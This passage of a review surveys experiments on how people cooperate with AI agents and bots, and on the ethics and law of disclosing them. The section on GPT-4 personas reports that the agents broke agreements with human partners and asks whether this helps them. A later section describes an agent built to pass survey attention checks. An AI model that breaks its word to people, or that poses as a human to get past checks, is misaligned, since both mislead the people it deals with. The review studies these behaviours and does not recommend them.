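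People did make simpler promises, such as saying that they would cooperate, and they probably kept most of them. Before supergames with one chat, about 190 of participants' contributions (39 per cent) contained a commitment. Participants opened only about 43 of these supergames with defection. Even if all of those defections broke a promise, participants kept more than three-quarters of their promises in the opening round.

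### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Even when an agent can talk, people may not cooperate with it if they dislike the way it plays or take advantage of it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, gave the same language model three different characters. The 1,152 participants, students at five Chinese universities, each played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, always with a new partner. The two players exchanged four messages before each choice. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

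Some participants played other people, and the rest played agents running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The agents differed only in a short description of their character, or persona:

- The cooperative agent aimed to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent aimed to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's interests, though less than its own.

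None of these descriptions told the agent which move to choose or whether to keep its promises. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half read that their partners could be either. These are the results for those who knew:

| Persona | Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.11 standard deviations | about 10% |
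| Cooperative | −0.52 standard deviations | almost none |
| Selfish | −0.97 standard deviations | about 70% |

The last column is an estimate from the published effect sizes, on the assumption that cooperative agents kept every agreement.

Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did. The difference of −0.11 was not significant (p = 0.3), but a small penalty may remain, because with 144 participants in each group the result is compatible with anything from about a third of a standard deviation less cooperation to a tenth more. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), the published version of the study, reports the same conclusion about the three personas.

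People cooperated less with the selfish agents, which is unsurprising because those agents usually defected. The result for the cooperative agents is more surprising, given the game's payoffs. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 10 points and the partner gains 60, so cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who values the partner's points at more than a sixth of their own. With a defector, the player gives up 30 points and the partner gains only 40, so the threshold rises to three-quarters. If people had cared equally about all the agents, they should have cooperated most with the ones that were certain to cooperate. They must have cared less about the cooperative agents, or felt less obliged to them, as the exploitation view predicts.

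Participants rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy, more likeable and fairer than human partners. But they expected other people to treat the two kinds of agent differently. After the games, participants could earn a bonus by guessing how often others in the same group had cooperated. Guesses were highest for the fair agents, higher even than for human partners. Participants disagreed about whether others would return the cooperative agents' kindness or exploit it.

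These guesses predicted cooperation better than any other answer in the survey. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents succeed by establishing cooperation as a social norm. But participants guessed after playing, so someone who had cooperated with a fair agent might have assumed that most people had done the same, even if no belief about a norm had influenced the choice.

### Whether broken promises help

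Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the fair agents' success to broken promises. Across all three kinds of agent, participants cooperated most when their partners broke a few agreements, less when they broke none, and least when they broke many. The researchers compare this to strong reciprocity, the human tendency to cooperate willingly but stop cooperating with those who don't return it. Human experts who read the fair agents' reasoning judged that these agents had mostly broken agreements to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome, whereas the selfish agents had mostly done so for a higher payoff.

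This does not establish that an agent gains by breaking its word. The agents that never broke an agreement were mainly the cooperative ones, and they also wrote different messages and had a different reputation with participants. To test this, an experiment would have to keep an agent's messages the same and change only how often it broke its promises. GPT-5.2's success also suggests that an agent doesn't need to break promises to do well, at least in repeated games. It rarely defected first, but unlike the cooperative persona, it usually responded to defection.

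Some of the machine penalty may have remained in how people treated their own promises. Participants more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with other humans, but in general they broke agreements more often when the partner was an agent. The fair agents may have matched humans partly because they secured more promises, not because people took promises to machines as seriously as promises to people.

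### Rewards and punishments in groups

In the experiments with language models, any pressure on people to cooperate came from the agent. Makovi and colleagues instead let players put pressure on one another. Nearly 2,000 people took part in their public goods experiment. The players labelled as machines were really other participants, so the researchers could measure the effect of the label under each set of rules.

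In some conditions, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reward or punish individual members. The table shows how many fewer tokens per round people contributed when they thought their partners were machines:

| What players could see and do | Gap in contributions (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
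| See contributions and reward members | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish members | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, whether people thought their partners were humans or machines, but the gap between the two groups closed only when people could use both. With both available, people who thought they were playing with machines gave 1.8 tokens more than with only one (p = 0.025). People who thought they were playing with humans gave one token less, though that change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.170). If both estimates are right, about a third of the narrowing came from this second group giving less.

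The evidence that both tools are necessary is weaker than the table suggests. In a direct comparison of the intervals, the gap was clearly smaller with both tools than with rewards alone (p ≈ 0.01), but not clearly smaller than with punishments alone (p ≈ 0.08). The last interval is also consistent with a remaining gap of up to 2.3 tokens.

Makovi and colleagues had not predicted this result, and they warn that their explanation is exploratory. They first looked at how often players used rewards and punishments. When only rewards were available, participants rewarded supposed humans at 73 per cent of opportunities and supposed machines at 47 per cent. When punishments were also available, these rates fell to 46 and 31 per cent. Supposed machines were rewarded less often in both cases, and this difference would not close a gap. Punishment was rare throughout, at 2 to 4 per cent of opportunities.

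A more promising explanation is how people responded to being rewarded. When only rewards were available, participants who had received two or three rewards from supposed humans kept their contributions steady. Those who had received them from supposed machines gave less in the next round, as if to test whether a smaller contribution would still earn a reward. They stopped doing this when players could also punish. In a statistical model of these choices, the difference between the two conditions was significant (p = 0.022), but the researchers chose the model after seeing the pattern.

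If they are right, a threat that players almost never carried out was enough to stop people from taking advantage of supposed machines. This would fit the exploitation view, since people who merely distrusted machines would have no reason to try to get the same reward for a smaller contribution. It is uncertain whether real machines would have the same effect. People gave all the rewards and punishments in the experiment, and they responded to unfairness as people do. An actual agent might reward low contributions or never punish, and players would eventually notice.

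### Faces, voices and descriptions

Some researchers have tried to make machines seem more human. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had participants play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner shown as a virtual face. The partner was always a program that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat, but some participants believed that a person controlled it. Some of the faces smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after exploiting the participant. Others did the reverse.

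People cooperated with the friendlier faces 69 per cent of the time and with the others 55 per cent (p = 0.020). The friendlier faces raised cooperation by 18 percentage points when participants thought the partner was human and by 10 points when they thought it was an agent. De Melo and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias against agents because only the first increase was significant. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two increases (p = 0.486), although with only 84 people it could easily have missed a real difference.

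Speech had a larger effect in an experiment by Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*. Students in Milan made their first choice in a prisoner's dilemma online, without knowing what kind of partner they had. They later came to a laboratory to meet the partner, who was either a doctoral student or NAO, a small humanoid robot, and to play again. If the first round had not ended in mutual cooperation, the partner responded to the result half of the time with an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment. The table shows how many of these 305 students then cooperated:

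| | Partner did not comment | Partner commented |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 56% | 74% |
| Robot partner | 38% | 63% |

A comment from the robot raised cooperation by 25 points and a comment from the human raised it by 18, so the gap between the partners fell from 18 points to 11. Maggioni and Rossignoli conclude that dialogue removes the difference. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but neither was the reduction. According to their main statistical model, a comment could have narrowed or widened the gap by more than 20 points. They also cannot tell whether the robot's speech made it seem more human or simply reminded students that they ought to cooperate.

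In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describing a machine opponent as a language model rather than a rule-based program made almost no difference to how often people cooperated overall. Thirty people played 50 rounds against each of three supposed opponents, all of which were GPT-4 Turbo. They cooperated 54.0 per cent of the time with the supposed human, 47.5 per cent with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7 per cent with the opponent they knew was a language model, although most of them used language models every day.

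The gap came mainly from the men, who cooperated 58 per cent of the time with the supposed human, 51 per cent with the language model and 42 per cent with the rule-based program. Women cooperated slightly more with the rule-based program than with the supposed human. With 15 people of each sex, these differences justify little more than further research, especially since larger experiments have found no reliable effect of the player's gender on the machine penalty.

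### Raising cooperation and closing the gap

Conversation is the most effective known way to get people to cooperate with a machine. A brief exchange was enough with both a modern language model and a scripted robot. Rewards and punishments also raise cooperation, and either works if that is the only aim. None of these remedies alone has been shown to close the gap between how much people cooperate with machines and with each other, because most also raise cooperation between people.

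The strongest evidence that the drop can be removed concerns two other remedies, sanctions and the agent's character. Makovi and colleagues found a drop, but none when players could both reward and punish. Wang and colleagues found a drop with cooperative agents and no clear drop with fair ones, although both kinds of agent talked. In both experiments, players had some reason not to take a partner's cooperation for granted.

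Retaliation alone does not seem sufficient, since S++ punished defection in the 2019 experiment and the drop persisted. Conversation alone does not seem sufficient either, since people took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they talked. GPT-5.2 both talked and retaliated, and people cooperated with it as much as with one another. Perhaps an agent needs to explain what it will do and also stop cooperating when its partner stops. Researchers could test this with agents that talk, retaliate, do both or do neither, comparing each with a partner who plays the same way but whom participants believe to be human.

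The choice of remedy also depends on who is in the group. When people cannot tell which other players are machines, Makovi and colleagues recommend using either rewards or punishments, and combining them only when it is important that people treat machines and humans alike. They expect most designers to choose rewards because punishment causes resentment. In their experiment, using both worked no better than using one in groups whose members believed everyone was human.

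## Whether playing with machines changes how people treat each other

Several experiments suggest that playing with machines changes how people treat each other, so the harm to a mixed group may go beyond reduced cooperation with the machines. This could happen in three ways. People may carry habits from playing with a bot over to their next human partner. They may expect less of other people, for instance because those people could be taking advice from an AI. Or they may be unsure whether the usual norms of sharing and punishing apply when a machine is involved, and stop holding each other to them.

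### Habits carried to the next partner

The bot label's effect on the first partner was only half of what Harrell and Traeger set out to measure. After ten rounds with a program labelled as a human or a bot, participants played ten more with a new partner, who really was another participant. The instructions said so truthfully. The table shows how the first partner's label and behaviour multiplied the odds of cooperating with the second partner (95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets):

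| First partner | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a bot, not a human | 0.48 (0.37–0.64) | 0.74 (0.64–0.89) |
| Played tit-for-tat, not at random | 3.11 (2.09–4.56) | 1.93 (1.51–2.38) |
| Always cooperated, instead of playing at random | 1.86 (1.24–2.66) | 1.60 (1.26–1.98) |

If someone had a 50 per cent chance of cooperating after playing with a supposed human, their chance after playing with a supposed bot would be about 32 per cent in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second.

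The second experiment gives the more reliable estimate. In the first, Harrell and Traeger paired people from the same condition, so two people who had just played with a supposed bot could discourage each other further. These participants were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. In the second, they formed pairs without regard to condition, and these doubts no longer differed by whether the earlier partner had been labeled a bot.

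The first partner's behaviour carried over about equally whether participants thought that partner was a human or a bot. A bot that played well could therefore make up for some of the effect of being labelled a bot. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating at the start of the new game were about 1.43 times (0.74 × 1.93) as high for people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot as for people whose supposed human partner had played at random. This benefit had gone by round 5. A first partner who always defected had no effect at the start but reduced cooperation from round 4 onwards.

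The label's effect probably isn't just a habit of defecting that people carry over from playing with a supposed bot. The odds in the table already account for how often each participant cooperated with the first partner, which removes much of the effect of such a habit. This adjustment may even make the label's effect look too small, because someone who cooperated in six rounds out of ten with a supposed bot is probably more cooperative by nature than someone who did the same with a supposed human.

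Harrell and Traeger suggest that reduced empathy carries over instead. In the second experiment, participants who had felt less empathy for their first partner cooperated less with their second, and this lower empathy statistically accounts for about a third of the label's effect. But the researchers measured empathy and did not vary it, so something else may have lowered both empathy and cooperation. They also suggest that people who are used to a predictable bot may find a human partner riskier.

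The experiments also had no comparison group that skipped playing with a first partner, so they cannot show whether playing with a bot makes people less cooperative or playing with a supposed human makes them more cooperative.

Yasseri and colleagues describe a driving experiment that is closer to a test of habit. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to get past each other repeatedly. Automatic steering assistance made them less likely to take turns giving way, and this continued after the researchers switched the assistance off. The machine was a steering aid rather than a partner, but it had taken over the manoeuvre through which the drivers would otherwise have learned to return a favour.

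Interacting with a machine may also affect how people judge others. In two preregistered studies with 1,261 participants, *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) found that people evaluated others more harshly after interacting with an AI than with a supposed human. However, Mutzner and colleagues found no drop in cooperation after people played in groups with one supposed AI.

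### Lower expectations of other people

People may also treat each other differently if they know that others can consult a machine, even if they never play with one. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool, who made all final decisions themselves. The main comparison involved 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. Half read that the same rule applied to everyone in their group, and the other half read that some members might use AI to help them decide.

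Participants first played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each member divided 20 hours between a private project and a group project. The group project paid according to the smallest contribution:

payoff = 20 − own hours + (1.6 × fewest hours contributed by any member)

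If everyone contributes all 20 hours, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player gives up 1 for each extra hour and gets back 1.6 if all three others contribute at least as much, but nothing otherwise. The extra hour is therefore worth contributing only if the chance that all three will match it is above 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5 per cent. That chance is 73 per cent if each of them is independently 90 per cent likely to match it, but 61 per cent, which is too low, if each is 85 per cent likely.

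Atella-Suri and Kube expected the possibility of AI advice to lower contributions in the public goods game, where selfish calculation favours giving nothing. They expected it to raise them in the weakest-link game, since an adviser that reasons well should see that everyone gains from high effort. Contributions were in fact lower in both:

| Average response | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
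|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game (tokens)** | | |
| Contributed | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Expected others to contribute | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Thought others considered appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| **Weakest-link game (hours)** | | |
| Contributed | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Expected others to contribute | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Thought others considered appropriate | 10.1 | 9.0 |

Contributions fell by 22 per cent in the public goods game and 18 per cent in the weakest-link game. The evidence for both drops is borderline. The researchers report p-values of 0.042 and 0.031 from one-tailed tests of their predictions, but ordinary two-tailed tests on the published averages give about 0.07 and 0.05.

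Lower expectations seem to explain most of the drop in the weakest-link game. When the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about what others would do and what was appropriate, the drop shrank from 2.2 hours to 0.4 and was no longer significant. In the public goods game, the same adjustment left the drop at about 2.5 tokens, and controlling for how close participants felt to the others and for their general attitudes only reduced it to 2.2. But participants reported these beliefs after making their choices, so some may have changed their beliefs to justify what they had done.

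Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI. Their average rating was 5.0 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 when nobody could use it. But in the first case, participants rated their closeness specifically to the members who were allowed to use AI, and singling those members out may itself have made them seem more distant.

The possibility of AI advice did not turn many people into free riders. Atella-Suri and Kube also asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Conditional cooperators made up 73 per cent of participants when nobody could use AI and 80 per cent when others might use it. The share of free riders was 12 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second.

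But the conditional cooperators responded less strongly to others when AI advice was possible. They gave about 0.80 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, compared with 0.94 when nobody could use AI. Expectations about what others would give cannot explain this, because the question specified what the others had given. People may have felt less obliged to return a contribution that an AI might have recommended. The difference was not significant among all participants, so it needs replication.

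People had some reason to be unsure what effect AI advice would have. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each how to play the public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT usually recommended no effort and Gemini nearly always recommended maximum effort.

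Uncertainty about AI does not always lower cooperation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), cooperation fell only when people knew that ChatGPT had made the decision in their partner's place, not when they were unsure whether they faced a human or a language model.

The result in Bonn may have differed because participants there resented learning that others might have a tool they were forbidden to use. The researchers allowed another 80 participants to use AI, and they contributed just as little to the public good (7.1 tokens), which suggests that resentment was not the whole explanation. But some of these 80 may have followed an AI's advice to give nothing, so resentment could still fully explain the low contributions of those forbidden to use AI.

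### Uncertainty about which norm applies

People also judge one another by how they treat machines. Two years before their public goods experiment with sanctions, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people. Most took part in a game with four roles:

- A Beneficiary starts with nothing.
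- A Helper can keep all their money or split it equally with the Beneficiary.
- A Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the money of a Helper who did not share.
- A Trustor sees what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

The researchers varied which of the first three roles a bot filled. Changing only the Beneficiary from a human to a bot had these effects on play between the people:

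| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Share of money Trustors sent to a Helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of money Trustors sent to a Helper who had not | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust a Punisher gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Trustors sent nearly twice as much to someone who had refused to share with a bot as to someone who had refused to share with a human. This may be reasonable, but it weakens the incentives that support sharing in a human group. A Helper who is selfish towards a bot loses less trust and is less likely to be punished, and a Punisher gains little by punishing them. Generosity towards a bot is also a weaker sign that someone is trustworthy.

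Makovi and colleagues argue that part of the problem is uncertainty about what others approve of. In a third study, they asked 2,514 people what players should do and how many others would agree. Participants consistently underestimated how many would agree. Those who thought more people supported sharing trusted Helpers more for sharing, by about 2.6 percentage points for every ten points of perceived agreement. The link was weaker for punishing, and perceived agreement explained only a small part of the differences between participants.

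If uncertainty about the norm is a cause, telling people that others support sharing should increase the trust it earns. The researchers tried this twice, with mixed results:

- In the first test, Trustors read that 93 per cent of people thought Helpers should share. The extra trust a bot gained by sharing with a human rose from 44 to 55 percentage points, but there was no clear effect for humans who shared with bots.
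- In the second, Trustors read only that a majority thought so. This time the extra trust gained by humans who shared with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, with no clear effect for bots that shared.

These analyses left out participants who did not believe the information. The believers may already have been more inclined to approve of sharing with bots, which could produce a difference even if the message had no effect. When the researchers included everyone in the second analysis, the effect was no longer significant. The evidence that perceived agreement and trust are correlated is therefore stronger than the evidence that changing one changes the other.

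Bonnefon, a co-author of the studies, is more confident. In *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023), he says that making people aware of growing support for cooperating with bots is a better approach than making bots look human.

Unfair treatment by a machine may also weaken norms between people. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments with 2,425 participants. People who had received an unfair share from an AI were later less willing to punish another person's unfairness than people who had received one from a human. They also blamed the AI less than the other group blamed the human, which the researchers think made them less inclined to act against injustice. But Harrell and Traeger point out that these experiments did not include a fair or neutral AI, so contact with any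 AI might have had the same effect.

### Longer periods and real organisations

All of this evidence about carry-over comes from short encounters. Harrell and Traeger's participants took about 10 minutes on average in the first experiment and 13 in the second, and they met their new partner immediately after the old one. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. It could fade as people get used to working with agents, or build up if they do so every day.

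Participants in these experiments also dealt with strangers. In an organisation, people know their colleagues and will need their help again, so they have reasons to stay cooperative regardless of how they have just behaved with a machine. But they may also work with the same agent for months and see colleagues copy one another's behaviour. Makovi says it "remains to be seen" whether people act differently with bots outside the laboratory.

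Harrell and Traeger's participants also did not play with people and bots at the same time, as members of a mixed group do. In the colour coordination game, bots changed play between people who had no bot as a neighbour, but those bots were hidden, so a label cannot have been the cause. Harrell and Traeger used only simple programs, represented by a picture of a robot. An agent that talks might arouse more empathy and so do less harm, or its conversational habits might spread more easily. Gu and colleagues (2026), as reported by Yasseri and colleagues, call this second possibility "norm leakage" and suggest that flattering chatbots may make it worse.

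Even a lasting change in individual behaviour would not be a new social norm. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a norm also needs shared expectations, which people reinforce in one another over many encounters. To find out whether such norms form, researchers would have to follow the same people for months. A company that gave agents to some teams well before others would provide a useful comparison, as long as the researchers recorded how colleagues treated one another, not just how they treated the agents.

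## What this means for experiments that mix people and agents

Researchers who put people and agents in the same game have to decide what to tell the people, and that choice limits what they can learn. An experiment with hidden bots can show how the bots' behaviour affects people who don't know about them, but not whether the same bots would have the same effect on people who do.

### What to tell participants

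There are four main options:

| What participants read | What the experiment can estimate | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bots | How the bots' behaviour affects people who take them for humans | Suspicion, a sense of having been deceived, and results that fail under disclosure |
| Bots may be present | How the bots' behaviour affects people who are unsure | Suspicion changes how people treat one another |
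| Which players are bots | What happens when someone adds disclosed bots to a group | The label and the bots' behaviour change together |
| A false label for some partners | The separate effects of label and behaviour | Deception and disbelief |

Not telling participants that some players are agents suits research on settings where bots already go unnoticed, such as social media. But many experimental economists would call this deceptive even if the instructions contain no false statement, because people who read about "other players" will usually assume those players are human.

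Warning people that bots may be present avoids this problem, and experimenters can truthfully give the same warning to groups without bots. The warning can still change how everyone plays, as in the asset markets where the possibility of algorithms made bubbles smaller.

The warning also affects comparisons between labelled bots and unlabelled players. Suppose people cooperate *d* points less with a known bot than with a known human, and think an unlabelled player has a probability *q* of being a bot. If they adjust in proportion, they will cooperate *qd* points less with an unlabelled player than with a known human. The measured gap between unlabelled players and labelled bots is then (1 − *q*)*d*. If *d* is ten points and *q* is 0.3, researchers would measure a gap of seven points. They can reduce the guesswork by telling participants how many bots there are.

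Experiments that identify each bot most closely match settings where people must be told about agents. Researchers can separate the effect of the label from that of the bots' behaviour without deceiving participants by adding labelled bots that copy human play, like the imitator that Blonski and colleagues used. These bots won't match human play perfectly, because a program that draws on old choices cannot respond to new situations quite as a person would.

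False labels, as in the 2019 experiment, separate the two effects most directly, but only if participants believe them. If 15 per cent of those told "human" think their partner is a bot, and 5 per cent of those told "bot" think their partner is human, a true gap of ten points will look like a gap of eight. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two shares of disbelievers. The same formula applies when people doubt true labels.

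Economists have a partial substitute for deception called the conditional information lottery. Participants complete several tasks, knowing that only one contains real information and that only that one counts for payment. They could read "human" in one task and "bot" in another without anyone lying to them. But each participant then sees both labels, which may suggest that the researchers expect a difference.

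### The dispute over deception

Some economics journals refuse studies that deceive participants. The main argument for this ban is that deception harms other researchers. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter describe participants' trust in instructions as a public good that one deceptive study can damage for everyone. They tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them so afterwards and inviting them to a later experiment. The deception affected who came back and some of the choices they made.

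Psychologists have no such ban on deceiving participants. The Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes a survey of more than 500 researchers, in which economists thought a ban important and psychologists thought it harmful. The team that ran the survey also studied participants and found that those who had been through deceptive experiments were no more suspicious than others, and that suspicious participants made much the same choices as trusting ones.

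That finding is less reassuring for experiments with bots than for most others. Someone who suspects that a memory test has a hidden purpose may still remember just as many words. But in a study of how people treat humans and machines, a participant who doubts the partner's identity has not received the intended treatment. If members of a participant pool learn that researchers often pass bots off as people, they will be less likely to believe "your partner is human" in every later study they join.

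The economists' rule against deception is therefore a good default here, but an absolute ban would rule out some useful studies. Makovi and colleagues had to label real people as machines to see how players react to one another's rewards and punishments, because no existing program could have supplied quite the same reactions. Where a truthful design cannot answer the question, researchers can limit the damage by explaining the deception afterwards and by recruiting participants from pools that do not promise honesty.

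### Consent in advance

Ordinary informed consent doesn't work for hidden bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. They argue that people would instead have to agree beforehand on a policy that lets machines hide their identity in some circumstances.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding which partners are machines to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen. A jury agrees not to know who is playing because it expects to choose better musicians that way, and people might likewise accept not knowing which partners are machines if they expect to cooperate better. The researchers concede that the cases differ, since a screen makes hiring both fairer and more efficient, while a hidden bot may improve efficiency but compromise people's dignity.

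Unlike a jury member, who knows that there is a screen, someone talking to a hidden bot may not realise that anything is being withheld. In el-Showk (2019), *Human bias burdens bots*, Talal Rahwan says that a single disclosure policy may not suit every purpose. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt wants people to have, at a minimum, a right to know that they are dealing with a bot wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

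Advance consent is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in public life. A participant pool could tell people when they join that some future studies will include programs and won't always identify them. Those who object could opt out, and the rest could later play with hidden bots without having been lied to. But they would then know that bots may be present. A delay of a few weeks between joining and playing might weaken this suspicion, but researchers would still have to measure it. They would also have to check whether those who opted out were the most averse to machines, since their absence would make the penalty look smaller.

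### The legal duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but left this duty largely unchanged, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

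The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duty works, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. People must receive the information by their first interaction, so telling them after the game would be too late. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, or where it is obvious that a system is an AI. In its analysis of the draft guidelines, the law firm Covington reports that computer characters in video games might count as obvious but that helpdesk chatbots might not. A bot that passes for another participant is very unlikely to count as obvious.

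Many academic experiments nevertheless fall outside the duty. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Its definition of an AI system also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a bot that plays tit-for-tat is probably exempt whatever its purpose. It is less clear whether an experiment that uses a commercial chatbot is exempt, because the company did not develop the chatbot only for research.

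A company that tests agents on its own staff has a weaker case for not identifying them. The European Commission counts an organisation as a provider if it builds a chatbot and puts it into service for its own use. If the company introduces agents to some teams before others to study the effects, it will probably have to identify the agents, since they also do ordinary work.

Researchers may therefore be free to test a hidden language-model agent even though nobody could lawfully deploy it without disclosure. If they want their results to apply to real products in Europe, they need at least one group of participants who know about the agent.

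### Computer players as a control

Experimental economists have also often used computer players to find out how much apparent generosity is really a mistake. They treat whatever people contribute when grouped only with computers as confusion, because no other person benefits.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, by Houser and Kurzban, applied this reasoning to 52 students at the University of Arizona. Twenty played in groups of four people, and each of the other 32 played with three computers. In each of ten rounds, players had 50 tokens, and every token they contributed paid half a token to each group member. The computers together gave as much as three people had given on average in the human groups. The students playing with computers learned this total before choosing, and read that their choices could not affect it.

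| Share of tokens contributed | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 62% | 46% |
| Last round | 51% | 14% |
| All rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% |

Houser and Kurzban conclude that confusion accounts for 54 per cent of contributions in the human groups (28.6 ÷ 52.8), and that its decline explains the whole fall in contributions over time. But if the difference between the human and computer columns measures social motives, those motives more than doubled during the game, from 16 percentage points to 37. It seems more likely that confusion faded faster among people playing with computers than that people became kinder. Houser and Kurzban warn that their computer version may have made the incentives easier to see.

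In a comment on the experiment, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) avoided using computer players. They withheld the information people needed to understand the game, then compared how contributions changed in this version and in an ordinary game. Learning by confused players accounted for at least 41 per cent of the change in contributions.

Other researchers have used computer players to question whether conditional cooperation is a social preference. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people divided into the same types whether they played with computers or with humans. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, classified 845 people by how much they would give in response to each possible contribution by the others. With humans, 76 per cent were classified as conditional cooperators, and with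 computers, 69 per cent were. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans but gave nothing to computers, the pattern expected of people who understood the game and cared about others.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, reached the opposite conclusion after giving participants more training. People contributed more with humans than with computers, and almost all of them could say which contribution would earn them the most. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment failed another question, not realising that the most profitable contribution in a round is the same whatever the others give. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion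 cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the study had no group with less training, so it cannot show that training reduced confusion. Participants also still gave a substantial amount to computers.

Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that people gave to computers because of social norms. If that is right, computer players do not remove social motives, and researchers who subtract giving to computers from giving to people will mistake some social behaviour for confusion. Houser and Kurzban acknowledged a related risk, that participants might give to computers to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenters money.

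Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, tested whether a computer is a non-social partner. They had 41 men play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a supposed human, a computer and a roulette wheel, all run by the same program. The men cooperated about equally often with the human and the computer, and about 40 per cent more often with the computer than with the roulette wheel. They recommend the roulette wheel over the computer as a non-social control.

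The comparison has weaknesses. Every participant met the supposed human first, and 41 people are too few to show that the human and the computer had the same effect. A player might also cooperate less with a roulette wheel for selfish reasons, since building goodwill is pointless with a partner that seems to choose at random. A one-shot game would remove that reason.

This older research covers the same gap as research on the machine penalty. Houser and Kurzban's participants, for example, gave 24 percentage points less with computers than with people. An economist might see this as kindness towards people, while a researcher interested in bots might see it as a penalty against machines. Researchers need to check that participants understood the game before accepting either interpretation. Those who need a baseline free of social motives should add a random device rather than assume that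 a bot provides one.

### Undisclosed AI among participants

Online participants can now ask a chatbot how to play, or have an agent complete the whole experiment. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on MTurk had used a language model for a text-summarising task. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. Neither study measured how many people hand over their decisions in economic games, where choices are quick and there is little text to write, but Westwood's result suggests that researchers cannot rely on attention checks to find out.

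Undisclosed AI could distort a study of the machine penalty. If AI makes the decisions for a fifth of the supposedly human players and ignores whether a partner is labelled a human or a machine, a true penalty of ten points will look like eight. If the AI responds to the labels, the measured penalty could be too large or too small.

The other distortion comes from what participants believe about their partners. As people come to suspect that their "human" partners are using AI, they may treat those partners more like machines. The measured penalty would then shrink over time even if people's attitudes toward machines stayed the same. A smaller penalty in a new experiment than in the 2019 one would therefore not be enough to show that people have grown used to bots.

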